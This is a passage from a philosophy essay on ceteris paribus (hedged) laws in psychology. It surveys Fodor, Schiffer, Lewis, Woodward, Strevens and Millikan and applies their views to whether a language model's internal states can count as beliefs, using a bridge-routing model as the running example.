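Lange attributed the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel, but Earman and Roberts think this misreads him. Hempel was concerned with how to apply a theory whose laws have no exceptions. To calculate the planets' orbits from Newton's laws, for example, an astronomer has to assume that no significant forces other than gravity act on them. That assumption can be stated in full as the condition that the total force on each body equals the gravitational force on it. Newton's laws themselves need no hedge. Some philosophers cite Hempel to show that even the laws of physics need hedges, which would make the hedges in psychology look respectable. Earman and Roberts reply that Einstein's law of gravitation contains no *ceteris paribus* clause.

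For Earman and colleagues, the decisive problem is testing. Suppose that, *ceteris paribus*, all Fs are Gs, and that something is an F. We can't infer whether it is a G, or even how probable that is, because other things may not be equal. To get a prediction, researchers have to add that nothing is interfering. If they can check this, they could write that condition into the law and drop the *ceteris paribus* clause. Otherwise, the prediction depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

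Both sides of the dilemma cause trouble for a Ramsey–Lewis definition. On the strict side, the driver whose truck is too heavy for the bridge was enough to leave the model without beliefs. Choosing different states for *x* and *y*, the variables for the belief and the desire, wouldn't help. Without the word "tend", the three laws of the bridge model together imply that whenever the model receives both a message that the bridge is open and a request for the fastest way to the hospital, it advises taking the bridge. This consequence concerns only the texts the model receives and produces, so the truck driver's case refutes it no matter which internal states a researcher chooses.

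Now suppose that each law includes the words "unless something interferes", and that any failure of the effect counts as interference.

1. Each law is then true whenever the effect follows, and also whenever it doesn't.
2. The laws are therefore true for any choice of *x* and *y*. Let *x* be the state the model is in when it has just processed a comma, and *y* the state that represents the colour blue. If a message about the bridge doesn't produce the comma state, something must have interfered.
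3. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true, and a model that has just processed a comma believes that the bridge is open.

Lewis would reject the third step, because he requires that only one set of states fit the theory. On his view, the empty laws would leave the model with no beliefs either. Anyone who drops that requirement has to accept the conclusion about the comma.

Lewis's hedges don't obviously avoid the problem. He tolerates a few false platitudes, but practically all of them have exceptions here. Schiffer also doubted that the probabilities Lewis left unspecified exist. According to Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, Schiffer argued that the different physical states that can realize one mental state won't all have the same objective chance of causing a given piece of behaviour.

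### Schiffer's missing completers

A hedge might have a definite meaning even if nobody can spell it out. Schiffer and Fodor debated this possibility in the journal *Mind* in 1991, and Fischer Servi reconstructs the exchange. Schiffer and Fodor both assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that mental states are functional states and that if psychological laws are true, strict laws about the realizers of those states make them true.

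Suppose that a hedged law links a functional state A to behaviour B, and that R is one realizer of A. Fodor defines a *completer* as a condition C such that

- R and C together are strictly sufficient for B,
- R is not sufficient by itself, and
- C is not sufficient by itself.

If A is thirst and B is drinking, R might be a pattern of activity in certain nerve cells. C would include water within reach, working muscles, and no stronger competing pattern. The third clause ensures that R contributes to B. If a nurse poured water down the person's throat, the result would be the same with or without thirst, so the pouring isn't a completer.

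The simplest proposal is that a hedged law is true if and only if every realizer of A has a completer for B. This allows for exceptions, because a realizer has a completer as long as some condition would combine with it to produce B, even if that condition is currently absent. The law still makes a substantive claim, since it would be false if any realizer had no completer. Psychologists don't need to be able to describe the completers, which may belong to neurology or physics.

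Schiffer argued that on this proposal psychological laws would generally be false. His argument has three premises.

1. Many physically different states can realize the same functional state.
2. For a typical psychological law, some of these realizers probably have no completer for the predicted behaviour, perhaps because of how they are built.
3. The proposal makes a law true only if every realizer has one.

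A typical law is false if one realizer has no completer, even if the law works for all the others. Such a realizer would not produce the behaviour under any circumstances. A haemorrhage is a different kind of failure because it removes a completer that a healthy person has.

Two language models might each have a state with roughly the role of wanting the driver to arrive quickly. In both models, the state makes the recommended routes shorter. It also affects what the first model says about when to leave, but in the second model no path through the network leads from the state to anything about time. The second model's state therefore has no completer for the law about departures, so the proposal makes that law false even though the first model follows it perfectly.

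Functionalists could limit the problem by applying the laws to one species or one network at a time, as they already do with the requirement that only one set of states fit. The law about departures would then be true of the first model and false of the second. But this helps only if a state has a single realizer within each network. If the state of taking the bridge to be open has one realizer when a model reads English and another when it reads French, Schiffer's argument applies within that model.

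Fodor replied by relaxing the condition. On his revised account, a hedged law about A is true if each realizer of A has a completer either for that law or for many of the other laws about A. His reason comes from functionalism, on which a state realizes thirst because it behaves as the laws about thirst describe. A state can therefore fail one of those laws and still realize thirst if it satisfies many others, though it couldn't fail most of them. By this standard, the second model can want the driver to arrive quickly, provided that its state does enough of the other things such a desire should do.

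On this reply, whether something is a realizer depends on which laws it satisfies, and whether a law is true depends on what the realizers do. The Ramsey–Lewis method allows this, since it involves looking for all the states and laws together. But this dependence means a researcher can't first establish that a certain direction is a belief and then check whether the laws of belief hold of it.

### Thirst and salt

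Peter Mott objected in 1992 that Fodor's condition is much too easy to meet. His example is the supposed law that, *ceteris paribus*, a thirsty person will eat salt. Probably no realizer of thirst has a completer for this law, but every realizer has completers for many other laws about thirst, and on Fodor's account that is enough to make the law about salt true. Fischer Servi notes that, if the objection works, any statement about thirst also qualifies as a true law, even a contradictory one.

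Arnold Silverberg's repair adds the requirement that if a realizer has no completer for a law, sufficiently many of the other realizers must have completers for that law. This keeps the law about departures, assuming that most systems with the desire are like the first model. It rules out the law about salt, since few if any realizers of thirst lead to eating salt. Silverberg was dissatisfied with this repair because "sufficiently many" seemed to him as vague as the *ceteris paribus* clause it was supposed to explain.

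Fischer Servi thinks Fodor never needed the repair. On her reading, he starts with a network of laws and asks only what makes its members true. He doesn't offer a test for what belongs in the network, and a statement as absurd as the one about salt would never have been in it. She also thinks functional psychology can get by with a vague "many", as it does with other vague terms. This defence is reasonable for human psychology, where people have long experience of which generalizations about thirst are worth taking seriously. It is weaker for a language model because researchers haven't agreed on a list of laws for the states of a transformer, and anyone who assumed one would be assuming much of what the experiments are meant to establish.

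Mott also attacked the simplest proposal, on which every realizer needs a completer. He started from three principles that he thought any functionalist would accept: for every true psychological law, some further mental state would reverse the effect; a law and its opposite are never both true; and whatever realizes a combination of two mental states also realizes each of them. In the case of thirst, a contradiction follows in four steps.

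1. Thirsty people drink, *ceteris paribus*. By the proposal, every realizer of thirst has a completer for drinking.
2. Thirsty people who believe that the glass is poisoned don't drink from it, *ceteris paribus*.
3. Whatever realizes the combination of thirst and this belief also realizes thirst. So it has a completer for drinking, and by the proposal it is also a law that thirsty people who believe the glass is poisoned drink from it.
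4. This law and the one in step 2 are opposites, so they can't both be true.

Fischer Servi questions the first and third principles. Against the first, she suggests that a newborn's search for the breast when it wants milk may fail only for physical reasons. Against the third, she describes a small child playing with blocks who wants both to keep building and to sleep. Such a child sometimes resists sleep until he suddenly kicks the tower down. A child who wants to keep building but also loves to see towers fall sometimes suddenly kicks the tower down too. If both pairs of desires amount to the same state of conflict, something could realize the first pair without realizing a desire to sleep.

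She presents this as a doubt rather than a refutation, and says the question is ultimately empirical. Experiments on networks could test it. If a model represented "the bridge is open but the truck is too heavy" by adding two directions together, the principle would hold for that pair, but it might not if the model used a separate pattern for the combination.

### Interference that has to be confirmed

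In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried a different approach. They didn't try to say exactly when a hedged law is true, and looked instead for conditions that would be enough to keep it from being empty. They compared the hedge to a cheque. Whoever asserts a hedged law promises to explain each exception by something for which there is independent evidence, and if they can't, the cheque was no good. In simplified form, "*ceteris paribus*, As are Bs" is true and not empty if

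- A and B are the kind of properties that can appear in laws,
- every A either is a B or fails to be one because of some factor that also explains something else, and
- in at least one actual case, either the law explains why an A is a B or an independent factor explains why it isn't.

Requiring independent evidence of interference deals with the example of the runner. The only evidence that sunny Tuesdays in March prevent a four-minute mile is that the runner failed to run one on such a day. But a brain haemorrhage that explains why a man didn't go to the fridge also explains why his speech is slurred, and a scan can confirm it.

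Earman and Roberts found that the conditions still admit far too many supposed laws. Take the claim that, *ceteris paribus*, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball doesn't, and its molecular structure explains why. The same structure explains some of the ball's thermal properties, so it is independent in the required sense. Every other ball that doesn't conduct has a similar explanation, so the law meets the conditions even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Earman and colleagues give another example, that white substances are safe to eat. There is presumably a well-supported chemical explanation for each one that isn't.

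Fischer Servi shows that the problem also arises in psychology. By the same reasoning, "if Bob is depressed, he will get cancer" would count as a hedged law as long as some physical factor explains both why he doesn't get cancer and something else.

An obvious remedy is to require A to be relevant to B. Earman and Roberts don't see how to do this without circularity, because they think we understand this kind of relevance through our notion of a law. Fischer Servi considers requiring that A and the interfering factor explain the failure only together. This excludes the claim about spheres, since the wood explains the failure by itself. But a stroke also explains a person's inaction by itself, so the requirement would exclude the law about wanting and believing too.

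Gerhard Schurz proved that a hedged law of the form "As are Bs" that meets Pietroski and Rey's conditions amounts to little more than the claim that, for each A, there is an independently identifiable deterministic cause of its being or not being a B (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the result). This claim is too weak because it doesn't connect A with B, and its requirement of deterministic causes is too strong because many sciences deal with random processes.

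Pietroski and Rey's conditions are too weak for language models because they are so easily met. With frozen weights, the text determines the next-token probabilities. Suppose someone proposes the "law" that, *ceteris paribus*, the model advises taking the bridge whenever it represents the colour blue. When it represents blue but doesn't give that advice, researchers can find other activations that explain the output, and can usually confirm them independently through their further effects. Almost any feature would therefore count as a cause of almost any output under these conditions. So explaining why a supposed belief failed to affect the output on some prompt is very weak evidence that it is a belief.

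### Too many completers

Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, judges the main analyses of hedged laws to be complete failures on their own terms. His best-known counterexample is the supposed law that all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared, where *n* can be any number. A charged particle in an electric field of the right strength does accelerate at that rate. Neither the charge nor the field is sufficient alone, so the field is a completer, and every charged particle has one for every value of *n*.

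The charge, unlike the shape of a wooden ball, is relevant to the effect. Schurz gives a similar example of a law, that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo. A kangaroo standing there completes the law, and looking to the right does contribute to seeing the kangaroo.

The proposals do differently on different cases.

| | A sound law that one realizer can't follow | Thirsty people eat salt | Spheres conduct electricity | Charged particles accelerate at *n* |
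|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every realizer has a completer | Wrongly rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Wrongly accepts |
| Fodor's reply | Accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts |
| Silverberg's repair | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Wrongly accepts |
| Pietroski and Rey | Accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts |

Silverberg's repair rules out the law that spheres conduct electricity. A copper ball would conduct, but copper conducts in any shape, so under the third clause of Fodor's definition the copper isn't a completer. The law still counts under Fodor's reply, because spheres obey many other laws, such as the one about rolling down slopes.

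Silverberg's success with salt is less secure than it looks because it depends on Mott's assumption that realizers of thirst have no completers for eating salt. A thirsty woman who wrongly believes that salt relieves thirst would eat some if it were in front of her. Neither the thirst nor the belief would be enough on its own, so the belief, together with the salt and working muscles, has the form of a completer. If it counts as one, the absurd law is true again.

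Schiffer's argument requires completers to be scarce and Woodward's requires them to be plentiful, so much depends on what a completer may include. If it may include any physically possible change, adding the missing connections would give the second language model a completer for the law about departures. Schiffer's argument would then be much weaker, but almost every hedged law would be true. If completers may include only circumstances that leave the system as it is, Schiffer's argument holds. Woodward's also holds, because an electric field doesn't alter the particle's charge.

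The electric field, the kangaroo and the mistake about salt are all unusual circumstances. Earman and Roberts suggest that when philosophers call something a hedged law, they generally mean that the completing condition holds in most of the cases to which scientists intend to apply the law. This would exclude all three examples, but the hedge then has a definite meaning only if "most of the intended applications" does. For human psychology, Earman and Roberts count severe neurological malfunctions as outside the intended applications. The builders of the bridge model might also exclude novels in which a character crosses the river, but it would be harder to exclude ordinary sentences containing "not".

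Earman and Roberts also follow Mott in holding that a generalization isn't even a hedged law if researchers can systematically produce violations of it using the techniques of their own science. Psychologists can seldom do this with the law about wanting and believing, but researchers studying a network often can. If they find that their push towards "open" has no effect on negated sentences, they can produce more violations by writing more negated sentences. They could save the law by restricting it to sentences without negation, but it would then describe something less like a belief.

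## Functional definitions that tolerate exceptions

Completers were meant to let a law survive its exceptions. Lewis took a different approach and let the definition survive the failure of some of its laws. In his 1972 paper, Lewis suggests replacing the one long conjunction of platitudes with a *cluster*, which joins with "or" every conjunction of most of them. For the bridge model's three laws, if "most" means at least two, the cluster is

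(law 1 and law 2) or (law 1 and law 3) or (law 2 and law 3).

The model then believes that the bridge is open if some pair of states *x* and *y* makes this formula true and the model is in state *x*. The driver with the heavy truck is a counterexample to the strict version of law 3, but if laws 1 and 2 hold, the part of the formula that joins them is true, so the model still counts as believing that the bridge is open.

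However, laws 1 and 2 mention only what causes the two states. A pair of detectors that register messages and requests but have no effect on the advice would satisfy both. The result also depends on how we count the laws. If we split law 3 into separate laws for drivers, cyclists and ambulance crews, there are five laws, and the detectors satisfy only two. Common-sense psychology does not determine whether law 3 is one law or three.

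Giving some laws more weight would help with this. Lewis mentions, without endorsing, the possibility that some platitudes are so important that states that violate them don't come close to satisfying the theory. But if law 3 had that status in its strict form, the model would again count as having no beliefs because of the truck.

Lewis also states the idea more generally. Suppose the detective in his story says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. No one fits the story exactly as told, but Y is still Peacock. Lewis concludes that a theory's terms name whatever comes nearest to satisfying it, provided that one candidate is nearer than the rest and near enough. He thinks nearness is easy to understand, though hard to analyse.

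According to Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, a state that plays the role imperfectly may still deserve the name, but one that comes nowhere near playing it doesn't. How close a state must come is vague because speakers have never settled it. Lewis used to hold that a term names nothing if two candidates fit equally well, but he now thinks it may be better to say that it is indeterminate which of them the term names.

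The vagueness matters little for people, since most adults are far from the boundary, but the bridge model is close to it. Its state combines with destinations and departure times but has no bearing on negated sentences, and Lewis's answer does not settle a disagreement between two researchers about such a state.

### The creature's kind

The truck is a single exception to a law that otherwise works, so dropping the whole law seems excessive. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis defined a state as playing a role in a *population* if, with few exceptions, whenever a member of the population is in the state, the state has the causes and effects that the role specifies.

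In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott points out that "with few exceptions" can mean two things. It can mean that almost everyone in pain winces, flinches and says "ouch", or that everyone in pain does almost all of these things. Elliott thinks both readings are too strict and combines them, so that almost everyone in pain does almost all of these things.

Lewis wanted his account of pain to allow for two unusual cases. A madman's pain has strange causes and effects, but he is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in humans generally. A Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects but a different physical basis, and the Martian is in pain because that physical state plays the role of pain in Martians.

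Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends this to beliefs and desires, and compares the madman to a faulty pocket calculator. In the Texas Instruments 58C, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. In one 58C, a factory defect makes the state do something else. Lewis thinks we would rightly say that this calculator still has the number in register 17 whenever it is in that state.

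This approach looks well suited to neural networks, which people also copy in large numbers. A company might fine-tune one base model into 900 copies that give travel advice and 100 that write thrillers. Suppose that messages saying the bridge is open push activations along the same direction in every copy. This affects the route in the travel copies, but in the thriller copies it only affects whether a chase ends at the river. If the kind is all 1,000 copies, a thriller copy is like the defective calculator and believes that the bridge is open, but if the kind is only the 100 thriller copies, the state doesn't play the role of belief in any of them.

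Lewis's 1980 paper lists four considerations for choosing a population. A population is better if it includes us, since "pain" is our word, if it includes the creature in question, if the creature is not exceptional in it, and if it is a natural kind such as a species. These considerations don't settle which population to use for a thriller copy. The copy belongs to both groups and is exceptional only in the larger one, and neither group is much like a species. Lewis accepts that when different kinds give conflicting answers, it is indeterminate what the creature believes. We can then attribute only the beliefs on which the answers agree or, more daringly, every belief that any of them assigns.

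A stranger consequence is that a copy's beliefs depend on other copies. If the company deleted 850 of the travel copies, thriller copies would be in the majority and might lose a belief without any change inside them. Lewis reduces this problem by counting merely possible members of the kind as well as actual ones. For humans, this group is fairly definite, because he includes only possible people with anatomy and laws of nature close to ours. But engineers can fine-tune a base model to do almost anything, so someone would have to decide which possible copies to include.

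Elliott raises a further difficulty, using six imaginary mice with five neurons each. The neurons are of two types, *a* and *b*. The first mouse has five *a*s, the next has four *a*s and one *b*, and so on down to a mouse with five *b*s. Mice with mostly *a* neurons behave one way and the rest another. The first three mice seem obviously to be in one mental state and the last three in the other. But if each group may contain one exception, we could just as well put the sixth mouse with the first two and treat it as mad. By choosing the groups differently, we can put any mouse in either state. The problem is worse in a population of millions, because moving one individual makes no difference to what is typical. Elliott concludes that on Lewis's definition anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs.

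One remedy Elliott considers is to prefer natural states to artificial ones. This would suit researchers who study networks, because they already look for simple structures such as directions. The remedy would favor a state like "far along this direction" over "far along this direction, except in copy 17".

Appealing to the kind doesn't help with the truck, though. Exact copies of the travel model have the same weights, so they all recommend the ring road and none of them is abnormal. If anything is abnormal, it is the request. The request can be one of the few exceptions that Lewis's definition allows, but only if someone has decided which requests to count and how often each occurs.

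### Generalizations with a stated range

Woodward rejected the existing analyses of hedged laws and thinks that causal claims don't need hedges. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* summarizes his reasons. A cause is usually not sufficient for its effect, and a causal claim may be true for only a few values of the quantities it mentions. The claim therefore can't state a law without exceptions, but it can still be scientifically legitimate.

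Woodward replaces the idea of a law with *invariance*. A generalization about how one quantity, Y, depends on another, X, is invariant over a range of interventions if it correctly describes how Y responds whenever someone intervenes to set X to a value in that range. An intervention on X is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. For example, a spring pulls back twice as hard when we stretch it twice as far, unless we stretch it so far that it deforms.

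On theories of this kind, laws with exceptions differ from universal laws only in degree, because both remain true under some range of changes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Woodward therefore rejects the traditional view that a generalization must be either a law or an accident.

For the bridge model, let *s* be how far an activation lies along the "open" direction, and *p* the probability that the model recommends the bridge. Suppose researchers find that raising *s* raises *p* when they push with a strength between −4 and 4 and the prompt is an English question about a car journey, with no negation. This claim contains no *ceteris paribus* clause. If a push of strength 40 makes the model produce gibberish, that isn't an exception to the claim, because 40 is outside the stated range.

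The heavy truck may not be an exception either. Raising *s* could increase *p* from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, as the generalization predicts, while the model still recommends the ring road. Under an empty hedge, the state the model is in just after processing a comma could count as a belief. That state now fails the test, because pushing the model towards it doesn't change *p*, and no one can excuse the failure by claiming that something interfered.

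A functionalist could use generalizations like this one as the laws in a Ramsey–Lewis definition. Being a belief would then seem to be a matter of degree, because one state can have the right effects over a wider range than another. This degree is distinct from credence, since a person's credence of 0.25 in rain may play the full role of a credence, while a state in a network might play only a small part of the role of certainty.

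The degrees wouldn't form a single scale. Suppose one state affects route advice in English and French but doesn't affect departure times, while another affects both route advice and departure times, but only in English. Each has a wider range than a state that affects only route advice in English, so we could say that each is more belief-like than that state. But we couldn't rank the two against each other without deciding how much each kind of case matters.

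Invariance alone doesn't determine how wide the range must be for a state to count as a belief, so a functionalist who borrows Woodward's view of causal claims has to choose. The two-switch program that satisfied all three laws has generalizations that hold perfectly, but only over a tiny range. While the request switch is on, the other switch determines whether the program prints "take the bridge". Woodward didn't propose his view as a definition of belief, so this example isn't an objection to it. Treating the problem as a choice of range makes it easier to discuss, since researchers can at least find out over which ranges each generalization holds.

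### Hedges that refer to a mechanism

Strevens keeps the hedge and explains how it could have a definite meaning even when the scientists who use it can't say what it excludes. In his view, a causal generalization is about a particular mechanism, its *target mechanism*, which scientists can pick out before they know how it works. For Strevens, "*ceteris paribus*, in conditions Z, Fs are G" is true if and only if

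when conditions O hold, then by way of the target mechanism M, conditions Z and the property F bring about G.

O is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees that whatever M needs to operate is present, that nothing interferes with M, and that nothing reverses its effect. Strevens assumes that M is deterministic, so M always succeeds when O holds.

Strevens's example is the generalization that ravens are black. Suppose biologists find some apparently healthy grey ravens and give up the generalization. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the birds' pigment. He thinks they would then conclude that the grey ravens were never counterexamples, because the generalization was about the natural mechanism that colours ravens. The absence of the pollutant was part of O from the start, even though nobody had heard of the pollutant.

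The generalization isn't empty, because the natural mechanism might have made ravens grey. The account also rules out the claim that, *ceteris paribus*, spheres conduct electricity, because the mechanism by which copper balls conduct doesn't depend on their shape.

Scientists can pick out a mechanism by pointing to examples. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found that certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud varied regularly in brightness and that the brighter ones had longer periods, but she didn't know why. According to Strevens, her generalization was about whatever made those stars vary, and it covered all other stars that vary by the same mechanism. He holds that two things have the same mechanism if they have the same causal explanation once irrelevant details are left out.

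Researchers could do the same with the bridge model. They might collect 200 ordinary conversations in which the model read that the bridge was open and told a driver to cross it, and let M be whatever process inside the model produced the advice in most of them. Under Law 3, when O holds, the belief and the desire cause the advice through M. If a separate process that handles weight limits overrode M in the truck driver's conversation, O didn't hold and the conversation isn't a counterexample to the law. If M worked normally and produced "take the ring road", the law is false. The researchers could find out which happened by examining the network.

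Using such a law to define belief raises a problem. A Ramsey–Lewis definition uses laws to identify the states, but on Strevens's account a law has no definite content until something has picked out its mechanism. Describing M as "the mechanism by which beliefs about bridges affect advice" would be circular. Replacing M with a variable, as we did with the belief and the desire, would avoid the circularity, but the definition would then require only that some suitable mechanism exists. Strevens rejects truth conditions of this kind because they are too easy to satisfy, since some absurd contraption connects almost any F and G. Strevens's example is a weasel that watches the pressure of a gas and hits a switch whenever the pressure rises.

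Picking out M by the 200 conversations avoids both problems, because we can describe the conversations without mentioning beliefs. But M might then be something very simple. In the program with two switches, M would be the switches, and law 3 would be true of them. We would need other laws, such as one about departure times, to rule the program out, and each of those laws needs its own mechanism.

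The model may also have no single mechanism. It might have memorized dozens of unrelated responses that happen to produce the same advice. Strevens compares such cases to "hysteria", a diagnosis that Victorian doctors gave to women whose symptoms had many different causes. He says that a hedged claim about hysteria is defective rather than false, because part of its meaning is missing. If law 3 were defective in this way, the definition would not determine whether the model believes that the bridge is open.

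Using human actions as the examples would avoid relying on a particular model's behaviour. But M would then be the human mechanism, and a network could have beliefs only if its actions had the same causal explanation as ours. Whether the definition is chauvinist would depend on how much detail a causal explanation should include.

### Soft laws

Terence Horgan and John Tienson don't think exceptions need to be justified. They developed their view in the late 1980s, when researchers were debating *connectionism*, the idea that the mind works like a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* quotes their claim that virtually all human cognition fits "soft generalizations but not hard rules".

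1. Almost anything a person knows may bear on a decision, and people can take many such considerations into account at once.
2. No list of rules about beliefs and desires could say in advance which considerations will outweigh which.
3. A connectionist network can settle the competition without such a list, because many influences act on the result at the same time.
4. If minds work like this, generalizations about beliefs and desires will have exceptions even when nothing has gone wrong.

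*A nonclassical framework for cognitive science* (Horgan and Tienson, 1994) places this in a broader theory with three levels. The top level consists of changes from one cognitive state to another, and the bottom level is the physical system. In classical cognitive science, the middle level is an algorithm. Horgan and Tienson replace the algorithm with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system moves through a space of possible states.

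Suppose a very simple version of the bridge model adds 3 to a score for "the bridge is open" and 2 for "the driver is in a hurry", and recommends the bridge if the total is above zero. A heavy truck subtracts 7, so the total is −2 and the model recommends the ring road. The belief and the desire still have their usual influence, but the truck outweighs it, whereas a brain haemorrhage would disrupt that influence.

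But this example also suggests a reply, because the rule for adding up the score has no exceptions and is about what the model represents. If every influence on the advice came from something the model represented, we could in principle write a hard rule for the advice, though it might be enormously long. To establish that the laws are soft, Horgan and Tienson must show that the advice depends partly on numbers that don't represent anything we could describe as a belief or a desire. That may well be true of large networks, but competition between influences isn't enough to prove it.

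Horgan and Tienson also hold that psychological laws differ in kind from basic physical laws, which have no ceteris paribus clauses. They add that applied physical laws describe an idealized world, while psychological laws describe the actual one. *Horgan and Tienson on Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2000) argues that they haven't made a persuasive case for either claim.

Rupert's view that a want pushes towards action every time could make soft laws more exact. In the simple model, the law about the belief would be that it adds 3, whatever the final advice, and a separate law would describe how the contributions add up. Researchers could test whether a direction makes such a constant contribution. The direction in the original bridge model doesn't, because pushing towards "open" has no effect when the prompt contains a negation.

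Without an addition like this, soft laws are of little use in a definition. Perhaps laws about belief should have exceptions, but that doesn't distinguish a soft law from a false one. Someone who claims that the comma state leads to advice about bridges could also call that a soft law.

### Doing without the laws

Some philosophers, including Schiffer according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conclude that there are no hedged laws to put in a definition. Schiffer thinks we can still explain what people do by what they believe and want. "She took the umbrella because she thought it would rain" can be true and useful even if no law connects such thoughts with taking umbrellas. His position causes much more serious problems for functional definitions than for everyday explanations. We could still say that the bridge model sent the driver over the bridge because it took the bridge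 to be open, but we would have no laws to define "took."

Earman and colleagues agree that sciences such as psychology have real achievements, but explain hedged statements without appealing to hedged laws. Their example is an oncologist who says that, *ceteris paribus*, smoking causes cancer. Asked what she means, she cites precise, testable findings, such as that lung cancer is more common among smokers and that certain compounds in smoke turn normal cells cancerous in the laboratory. Earman and colleagues suggest that her hedged statement is just a short, imprecise way of reporting these findings, which most philosophers would instead call evidence for a hedged law. Adding the statement to the findings would give her no new predictions.

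They also consider the possibility that, in making such a statement, the oncologist both asserts that findings of this sort exist and expresses a commitment to explaining cancer by smoking. This would explain why she might withdraw the statement but keep all the findings if she came to think that some third factor caused both the smoking and the cancer. Researchers could be in the same position with the bridge model. A high probe reading might accompany advice to take the bridge only because the phrase "the bridge is open" produces both.

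On this view, law 3 is shorthand for a collection of results, such as how often the advice followed a high reading and how much steering changed the advice. A functionalist could put the results themselves into the Ramsey sentence. The definition would then be testable, but it would apply only to the prompts the researchers had tried. Every new experiment would slightly change the meaning of "believes", and two teams that used different prompts would be talking about different states.

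Lange stated the dilemma about false and empty laws in 1993, but he doesn't accept the sceptics' conclusion. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), he argues that hedges are not "poisonously indeterminate" in meaning. He thinks the mistake is to assume that each law must correspond straightforwardly to a regularity. On this view, law 3 could be a law even though no exact pattern in the model's advice matches it, but a researcher would still have to recognize which failures count against it.

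In a reply, *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, Glymour argues that scientists can verify or refute at least some hedged claims "in the limit". This means that an investigator who keeps collecting data may change her verdict several times but will eventually settle on the right one, even if she never knows that she has made her last change. Earman and colleagues wanted a prediction about the next case, or at least a probability for it, and such a verdict provides neither. Someone who wants to know whether the bridge model is lying to a particular driver needs an answer about that conversation.

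## What normal conditions could be for a trained network

Several philosophers read "*ceteris paribus*" as "normally" rather than "in the absence of disturbing factors". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example. If the hedge only excluded disturbing factors, "*ceteris paribus*, there are no clouds in the sky" would be a correct law, because every cloud results from some disturbing factor. If the hedge means "normally", the law is false, because the sky isn't normally clear in most places.

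On this reading, law 3 of the bridge model becomes the claim that, normally, when the model takes the bridge to be open and wants the driver to arrive fast, it recommends the bridge. Only failures in normal conditions count against attributing the belief to the model. Applying the law therefore requires an account of what makes conditions normal for a network, which has no natural habitat.

### Normal as usual

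Gerhard Schurz takes "birds can normally fly" to imply that most birds can fly, which biologists can test by counting. "Normally" stands for a high objective probability of flying, given that something is a bird. Schurz expects this probability to be high because a living thing has to stay within certain states to survive, and selection has given it mechanisms that compensate for disturbances. The mechanisms sometimes fail, but a species in which they failed most of the time would have died out.

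Part of this explanation also applies to networks. If a disposition led to bad predictions on most of the texts where it mattered, training would have changed the weights that produced it. So we can expect useful dispositions to work in most of the training cases they affect, but this gives no reason to expect them to work on other inputs.

Suppose the belief and the desire occur together in 10,000 training conversations. In 9,500 of them the driver has a car and the model recommends the bridge, and in the other 500 the driver has a heavy truck and it doesn't. The probability that the model recommends the bridge is 0.95, so law 3 holds. A haulage firm then starts using the model, and 9,000 of its 10,000 such conversations are about heavy trucks. The probability is now 0.10 and law 3 is false, although the weights haven't changed. If having the belief depends on this probability being high,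 the model has lost the belief only because it is used in a different mix of conversations.

A state can also satisfy the law with high probability and still have a serious gap. If only one conversation in a thousand contains a negated sentence, a state that has no effect on negated sentences can satisfy the law 99.9 per cent of the time.

Wolfgang Spohn defines normal conditions by what a rational person expects, or at least doesn't rule out. He ranks possible situations by how exceptional they are. A journey by car might have rank 0, one by heavy truck rank 1, and one by heavy truck after engineers have reinforced the bridge rank 2. Law 3 needs to hold only at rank 0. This describes well how people reason with exceptions and exceptions to exceptions. But the haulage firm's dispatcher would give the truck journey rank 0, so the dispatcher and the researchers could disagree about whether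 law 3 holds without either being wrong about the model.

### What a trait was selected for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan denies that what is normal has to be common. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines a thing's *proper function* by its history. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F in either of two cases:

- it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did; or
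- it comes from a device that has the function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing things of this sort.

Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't pump, just as a defective can opener is still for opening cans. But if an ordinary causal role consists only of what an item is actually disposed to do, pumping blood isn't part of the causal role of a heart that can't pump.

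Millikan's normal conditions are those that explain how earlier items of the same kind succeeded when their success mattered for survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Other beavers then dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so danger is a normal condition for the signal to work, and it is also what the signal means. This could be true even if most slaps were false alarms. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that tolerating many false alarms can be sensible if it helps avoid missing a predator.

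Theories of this kind are called *teleosemantic* because they make what a state is about depend on its function. Their main attraction is that they allow for mistakes. If a state meant whatever causes it, a small fox that made Joan think "cat" would show that her thought had meant "cat or small fox" all along. Similarly, the sentence "the café on the bridge is open" might trigger the bridge model's "open" state. On a teleosemantic theory, this can count as an error, provided the state's function is to respond to open bridges.

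Training may count as selection even though it keeps adjusting one network instead of choosing among many. The philosopher Justin Garson has proposed that selection can consist in keeping some things and not others, without any copying. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from any of three processes that stabilize behaviour: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of a single system, and learning from feedback. Training a network fits the last of these.

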